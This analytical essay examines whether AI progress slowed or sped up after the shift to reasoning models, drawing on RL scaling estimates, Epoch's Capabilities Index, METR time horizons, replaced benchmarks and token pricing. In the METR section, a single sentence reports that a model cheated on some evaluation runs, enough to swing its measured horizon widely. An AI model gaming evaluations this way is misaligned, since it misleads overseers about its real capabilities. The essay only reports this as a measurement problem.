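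The trained model also writes long chains of steps when people use it, which raises inference compute, the computation it needs to answer. Ord compares two Anthropic models, one of which is probably the other with reasoning training added. The reasoning model could make good use of chains about 30 times as long as the other model could, and most of its gain came from the extra length.

The gains from reasoning models depended heavily on the subject. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced its first reasoning model, o1, and compared it with GPT-4o on a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy rose from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, noted large gains in maths and on law-school admission tests and negligible ones in English. They explain this by how much each exam depends on reasoning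 rather than on knowledge that a model can't work out for itself, such as the meaning of an idiom it has never seen.

### The o1 charts of September 2024

OpenAI's announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, the other against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. OpenAI removed the numbers from these axes, but Ord found a later version that shows each covering about a hundredfold range.

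On the inference chart, 100 times the compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. On the RL chart, it raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, or about 17 points per tenfold increase.

| | Pretraining law, 2020 | o1, RL chart | o1, inference chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis | Prediction error on text | Maths questions answered correctly at the first attempt | The same |
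| Horizontal axis | Pretraining compute | RL compute | Compute per answer |
| Effect of ten times the compute | Error falls 11% | Accuracy rises about 17 points | Accuracy rises about 30 points |
| Range | About 100-million-fold | About 100-fold | About 100-fold |
| Who pays, and when | Developer, once | Developer, once | Developer or customer, for every answer |

The new lines can't continue for long, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. At 30 points per tenfold increase, a score goes from 0% to 100% in a little over three such increases. The straight part is presumably the middle of an S-curve, as Ord points out. Developers have to switch to a harder test to show further progress. A power law in the loss has no such limit within reach, so Kaplan and colleagues could follow one metric over eight orders of magnitude.

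Narayanan and colleagues cite outside researchers who tried to reconstruct the chart and concluded that the inference line probably stopped at around 2,000 tokens per answer, sooner than it seemed to. When these researchers asked o1 to think for longer than that, it didn't. Another way to spend more inference compute is to generate many answers and pick one. On AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when it took the most common answer of 64, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000. But in a study by Narayanan and colleagues, when the checker was slightly unreliable, results on coding tasks peaked after about ten attempts and then got worse.

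Scaling also doesn't explain where the trend lines begin. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 beat GPT-4o because of a new method, without much more training compute.

### Whether "scaling" still meant the same thing

The heads of the AI companies rejected the idea of a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared to deny the reports, or at least what they implied (Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said people make such arguments at every stage of scaling (TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down?*).

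On 11 December 2024 Patel and colleagues compared AI scaling with Moore's law. They wrote that anyone who judged processors by clock rate would have concluded that progress had stopped in the 2000s, when the industry had moved on to multiple cores and other methods. They expected pretraining to become one source of improvement among several in the same way, and wrote that "the aggregate “scaling law” will continue scaling just like Moore’s Law".

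The comparison is apt, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. After clock rates stalled, throughput kept rising, but mainly for work that could be split between cores. Reasoning models similarly helped most with work that could be checked. Throughput also has a unit, while Patel and colleagues give none for their aggregate law, so nobody could plot it or find that it had broken. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPTs are maxed out* used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, calling scaling an observation of what worked at the time, "just like Moore’s law, which today rests in peace".

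Narayanan and colleagues alleged a switch in the same month. They thought o1 let companies "save face" when admitting trouble with larger models, by saying they were moving to inference scaling. They also warned that it was premature to declare the old kind of scaling dead. They argued that industry leaders could have a commercial interest in either promoting scaling or declaring it over, citing Ilya Sutskever, who talked up scaling at OpenAI, which needed to raise money, and called for new ideas once he ran a start-up with much less capital.

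The charge is fair to people who speak of one unbroken law, but less fair to OpenAI's original announcement. OpenAI published the o1 charts before the reports of trouble appeared, labelled both axes with the new quantities, and wrote that the constraints on the new approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". *o1 a technical primer* also distinguishes the old laws, which describe how more training compute improves predictions, from the new ones, which describe how more inference compute improves decisions.

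Researchers soon extended the term "scaling law" to charts of benchmark scores. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about which sentence comes next in ordinary text and rewarded it when its guess matched the real one in meaning. Their motive was that the supply of good text was growing more slowly than the supply of compute. Their "scaling law" plots benchmark scores against training tokens, although the task is still a form of text prediction and loss would have been a natural metric.

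### Training compute for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The inputs are easier to compare than the outputs. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to stay on that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

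Epoch AI explains this with an illustrative calculation. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the training that follows it. For a model like GPT-4.5, that would mean $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for later training. The new techniques can reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, which would bring the total to $22 million. The factor of ten is a rough estimate because the data are limited and it varies by benchmark. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have meant more experiments and more training problems, and it couldn't spare the time with Anthropic ahead in coding.

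The pattern extended beyond GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs of any kind grew fivefold a year, which would be about 56-fold over the same period, but those runs didn't produce the best models. So growth in training compute, the old input metric, did slow down for the leading models.

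Whether growth in total compute slowed depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A small model's total could also include the compute used for the large model that generated its training data. If Patel and colleagues are right about Claude 3.5 Opus, counting its compute would greatly raise the total for the smaller model that learned from it. An analyst could make the old trend look stronger or weaker with either choice, much as Nvidia could by counting dies or packages.

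### How long reinforcement learning can outgrow the total

RL compute could grow very fast at first because it began as a tiny part of total training compute. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute changes that total when pretraining compute is fixed.

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
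| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

In May 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that RL compute was growing tenfold every few months and would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, then slow to the general pace of about fourfold a year. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, reasoning training at the time typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ calculations, while the largest runs took more than 10²⁶. That left room for two or three tenfold increases, which would take 6 to 15 months at a rate of one every three to five months.

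xAI seems to have reached this point early. Ord reads a chart from its launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. These are outsiders' estimates, and companies define "reasoning training" differently, but the estimates all imply that RL compute could grow cheaply for only a short time.

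Epoch AI concluded from this that once RL made up a large share of total training compute, developers who wanted more RL would have to increase the total again. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What a gain from reinforcement learning costs

Ord's conclusion was much more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. His first evidence is the o1 charts, where the RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, is consistent with this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

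Ord then adds two older estimates that roughly 1,000 times the inference compute gives the same gain as 100 times the pretraining compute, which was the step between GPT generations. Doubling the three tenfold steps in 1,000 to six means that RL compute must grow a millionfold for the same gain. By his reckoning, developers had already made a millionfold increase by late 2025 while at most doubling their training costs. A second millionfold increase, starting from Grok 4, would take five years of the world's electricity production.

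The 10,000-fold figure has some support from two models, but the millionfold figure is much less certain because it squares an estimate of how much extra inference compute matches a GPT generation of pretraining. If 300 times the inference compute were enough, RL compute would need to grow 90,000-fold rather than a millionfold.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one RL algorithm as with another. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost.

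The two sides also seem to disagree about how RL compares with pretraining. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that tripling the compute for post-training, which includes RL, was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. On Ord's figures, matching a tripling of pretraining compute would take 27 times the RL compute. Part of the difference is probably in what each side counts as RL's contribution. Ord separates the benefit of longer answers from the benefit of RL, although models learn to use longer answers through RL. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't seem to separate them. The combined gain makes sense for someone who cares only about what the best model can do, but someone paying for each answer needs to know the two gains separately.

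That cost may fall. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of hard maths problems. In December, a later model needed 5 million for about the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. But each new level of ability is still expensive when it first arrives, and Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL gains come largely through longer answers.

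### A controlled study with chess models

None of these estimates comes from an experiment that varied pretraining and RL separately. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues did this with chess, where a program can check every move and small models take little compute to train. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to a billion parameters, to predict the next token in records of human games. They then taught models to write out possible lines of play before moving, and ran RL on chess puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move was right. The RL runs covered four of the ten sizes, starting each size from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

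They summarise the results in one formula:

score = f(L) + g × log₁₀(C/C₁).

The score is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the loss after pretraining, C is the RL compute and C₁ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives a higher score for a lower loss. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grows with the amount of pretraining text and, more weakly, with model size.

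The formula connects the old metric to the new one, because Shen and colleagues measured both on the same models. Developers had stopped advertising the loss and advertised scores after RL instead, but the loss still predicted the ranking of those scores almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. The two don't necessarily improve at the same rate, since f isn't a straight line.

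In this study, more pretraining raised the score at a given amount of RL and also increased the gain from each further tenfold increase in RL. RL that started from a weakly pretrained model improved the score little. The best way to split a fixed compute budget between the two changed as the budget grew. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. Extrapolating with the fitted formula, Shen and colleagues put the best share at about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million.

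When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one to succeed, however, RL hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, while more pretraining often helped. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes made the model more likely to choose a correct move that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Reporting only first-attempt accuracy, as the o1 charts do, therefore makes RL look more useful than the 16-attempt measure does.

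The models were tiny by industry standards. Their RL runs used at most about 10²⁰ calculations, while Ord cites about 10²⁵ for pretraining a leading model. Most of the runs also stopped well before the gains levelled off, so they can't show where RL reaches its limit. Shen and colleagues repeated the test on maths problems with a one-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again led to faster improvement during RL and higher scores afterwards.

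## Whether measured AI progress kept its pace after the shift

Shen and colleagues trained their own chess models, so they could compare loss and puzzle scores on the same models. Outsiders can't make that comparison for commercial models, so to find out whether AI progress kept its pace, they need a measure of results that covers models from before and after the shift to reasoning. That shift became public with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

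### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks rarely last long enough for this. Epoch AI notes that they tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models score close to the maximum and further progress no longer shows. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale, nearly 40 when Epoch AI launched it. The method comes from exam statistics. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

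score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Suppose both slopes are 1, and one model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a new one. By the formula, its ability is 1 unit above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 2 units harder. A later model tested only on the new test that scores 73% is 2 units more able than the first. Joining results from the two tests into one trend requires models scored on both.

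The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists some of the record-holders. The last entry comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the rest come from one Epoch AI dataset.

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |
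| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Scores shift slightly between editions, partly because Epoch AI has changed its statistical methods, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. In another edition, GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

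To test whether the pace changed, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The best fit puts the bend at 8 April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. This is a speed-up of 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%, though it could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of resampled versions of the data, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a change.

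### Why the bend comes before the first reasoning model

The bend came five months before the release of o1-preview. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% interval for the bend, 19 August 2024, is before that release. Reasoning models therefore can't account for the whole bend as Epoch AI estimated it.

The scores in the table partly explain the timing of the bend. The record rose by less than a point in the year after GPT-4, and then by almost six points in the three months to May 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, took the lead. Its score is also uncertain, with an interval from 125 to 134, so a single noisy estimate may have made the bend appear earlier.

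The requirement that the two lines meet also helps explain the early bend. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, two connected lines can approximate the jump only by bending before it. The steeper line gains 7.1 points a year on the flatter one, so a jump of three points in September 2024 would put the bend in April 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted the following six months of data, a period chosen in advance. On ECI, on an index of maths benchmarks and on METR's time horizon (discussed below), two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data can't show whether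 the pace changed suddenly or gradually.

Epoch AI's older dataset also allows a rough check on whether non-reasoning models slowed down. The best of them gained about 7 points a year from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025 before its reasoning version. That is close to the earlier rate of 8.3. Reasoning models gained about 16 points a year between o1-preview and Gemini 3 Pro. The rates of 7 and 16 each rest on two endpoints, and developers probably trained the later non-reasoning models with data and methods from reasoning models.

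### How much the index depends on its benchmarks

Lee splits ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on maths benchmarks, a record, but only 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. The gap between Astra's two scores equals almost five months of progress at the pace after the bend, so an index with more maths would have shown faster progress in 2026.

The measured growth rate is more sensitive than the ranking of models to which benchmarks are included. Zhu (2026) built a similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* from 64 benchmarks, ten of which link older tests to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs that models might have seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking (the correlation was 0.998), but it roughly halved the contribution of rising capability to Zhu's price index under two of three ways of handling measurement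 error. Under the third, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

This weakens one of Epoch AI's own checks. When Epoch AI added older models to its data, the ranking barely changed, and Epoch AI concluded that the general trends hadn't changed either. But Zhu's result shows that two scales can agree on the order of the models and disagree widely on the distances between them, and a claim that progress sped up by 85% depends on those distances.

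*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, makes a broader objection by comparing ECI with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the intervals come from modelling assumptions. The essay adds that benchmarks depend on the models, since people write tests for what current models can nearly do. The objection is a sound reason to doubt the exact ratio, but it has less force against the comparison of reasoning and ordinary models released in the same months, because any distortion of the scale there affects both.

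### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a metric with a real unit. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is this time horizon and t is how long a task takes a person, the success rate is roughly

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

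where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

METR runs old and new models on the same tasks, so its metric passes the overlap test better than any other measure of AI progress. The oldest models are an exception. In January 2026 METR moved to a new suite with more long tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, but did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on it, so their points come from the first suite (METR, 2026). Some later models have results on both suites, and the earlier results are in Epoch AI's copy of METR's data.

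| Model | First suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 | 320 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 171 days on METR's first task suite and every 151 days on its second, so changing the tasks alone made progress look about 13% faster. The trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, as METR acknowledges, but far more sensitive to the starting year.

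| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 295-fold |

All three rates come from the same analysis, and a speaker can pick whichever suits the argument. The progression from one rate to the next suggests acceleration, but rates measured over short recent periods are unreliable, as Farmer and Lafond found for other technologies. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025, compared with 210 historically. He thought progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but saw no very large jump even though developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning. Epoch AI similarly found a 40% speed-up in METR's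 data in October 2024, the month after o1-preview.

METR updated its chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons still double every 3.6 months. The two claims are consistent, because growth from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 40 hours in 13 months implies a doubling every 3.7 months.

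Measurements of long time horizons are much less reliable than measurements of short ones. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and METR estimated how long the rest take. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the difference between the lowest and highest figures is more than 16 months of progress. METR has since added longer tasks, but the title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

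The horizon also covers only software work. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for science questions, maths contests and programming doubled every two to six months. Models that operate a computer by looking at the screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter but improved at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

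### Replaced benchmarks

Indices like ECI need a steady supply of new benchmarks, and each replacement can hide a real trend or create a false one. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people find easy. Top models now score about 98% on the first version, so it can't measure further progress. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Someone who always follows the newest test sees only the steep part of each S-curve, because scores start near zero and people move on to a new test when they flatten. Progress would look rapid to that person even if each new test took twice as long to saturate as the last.

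A benchmark score can depend as much on the harness, the software around the model, as on the model itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. A chart from 30.2% to 99.9% would show a gain of about 70 points, more than half of it from the change of harness. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score.

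SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, lost its value for a different reason. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly could score only about 84%. Scores near the top can therefore understate progress because of faulty tests, or overstate it because of memorised answers.

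Error corrections explain little of the rise in scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. The best score on that tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) fixed errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. If every error had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% before the correction and 100% after it. On the same worst-case assumption, the 5% might have been 9% without the errors.

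### Price per token and price per completed task

Reaching the same ability for less money is also progress, but it matters what the money buys. Developers charge per token, while users want finished tasks:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used per task.

Reasoning models write long chains of steps, so the cost of a task can rise while tokens get cheaper. The cost of a task can also fall much faster than the token price. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beats its predecessor on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. On another test, it writes 22% fewer output tokens, so with the lower price its output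 costs only 38% less. The price of repeated input also fell by 60%, which probably helps most on long tasks where the model rereads the same material.

Both comparisons cover one pair of models. Zhu follows the whole market for text and code from January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 posted prices. Most other studies, including one by Emberson and Roodman (2026) that Zhu cites, track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score.

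| What falls in price | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| A token from the same model (Zhu) | 7% |
| A token at equal capability (Zhu) | 40%, with 29–59% across methods |
| A completed task at a fixed level, cheapest model (Emberson and Roodman) | 92%, or 13-fold |
| A completed task at equal capability, whole market (Zhu) | Not established |

The first two rows differ because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release better ones at similar prices. Byrne and colleagues found the same pattern in processors.

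Here too, the measured pace depends on the period chosen. In Zhu's index, the price at equal capability fell by more than half in 2025 and didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Half of the total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market.

Completed tasks may have become cheaper despite Zhu's result. The token counts come from one measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Those data are too limited to test the 13-fold claim. There is fairly good evidence that the cost of a task at a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, but the rate depends on the level chosen, which is why other estimates that Zhu cites range from nine-fold to 900-fold a year.

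### The developers' own measures

Companies can also measure how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help.

| Human time the task needs | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data refute the benchmark trends. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from ECI and METR's chart gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast.

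Much of the disagreement comes from the success rate each side uses. Applying METR's horizon formula to OpenAI's figures, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents evidently became much better at long tasks but stayed unreliable on short ones. These numbers are only approximate, because the calculation uses just two data points for each month and the 80% values lie well outside the range OpenAI reported.

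Naam is right that success on a clean benchmark overstates what a model can do in a messy job. METR itself expected a gap of up to tenfold, because it uses the times of skilled newcomers, and an expert who knows the code works faster. But a constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions that the researchers in OpenAI's data may hand over different tasks as agents improve. If they move on to harder ones, the success rate understates progress.

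METR also examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very uncertain about this estimate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

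The result depends partly on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold speed-up, and METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data from public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased models is reasonable if METR dates every model by the same event. If it dated old models by release and new ones by internal completion, the recent trend would look too steep, as it does for chips when their dates are mixed in this way.

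Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, and Naam cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. The acceleration across the industry is smaller. The Russian article gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of ECI, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

### Faster, steady or narrower

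On the best metrics, AI progress sped up after the shift. The top ECI score rose nearly twice as fast as before, and METR's time horizon also grew faster. This faster pace came from a new method. Ordinary models kept improving at roughly their old pace, but few of the leading models after 2024 were of that kind.

That conclusion has less independent support than the number of metrics suggests. Naam notes that a gain of about five ECI points corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own rate. The two metrics track mostly the same ability, and Epoch AI's maths index also overlaps with ECI. Because the metrics are correlated, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single test would.

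All of them also concentrate on maths and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth metric in Epoch AI's 2026 test, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems and no outside tools. A single straight line fits the WeirdML data best, which means they show no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such conditions. However, it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change of pace.

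There is even less of a record for work that needs judgement. METR's November update added some open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but in 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

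The evidence for uneven progress is therefore good, but it is mostly about how capable models are now. To show that judgement improved more slowly after 2024 than before, someone would have to run GPT-4 and its contemporaries on the same open-ended tasks as newer models and have people grade the results blind. Until then, the measured acceleration applies to checkable work. Its size, somewhere between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, is too uncertain to extrapolate for more than a year or two.
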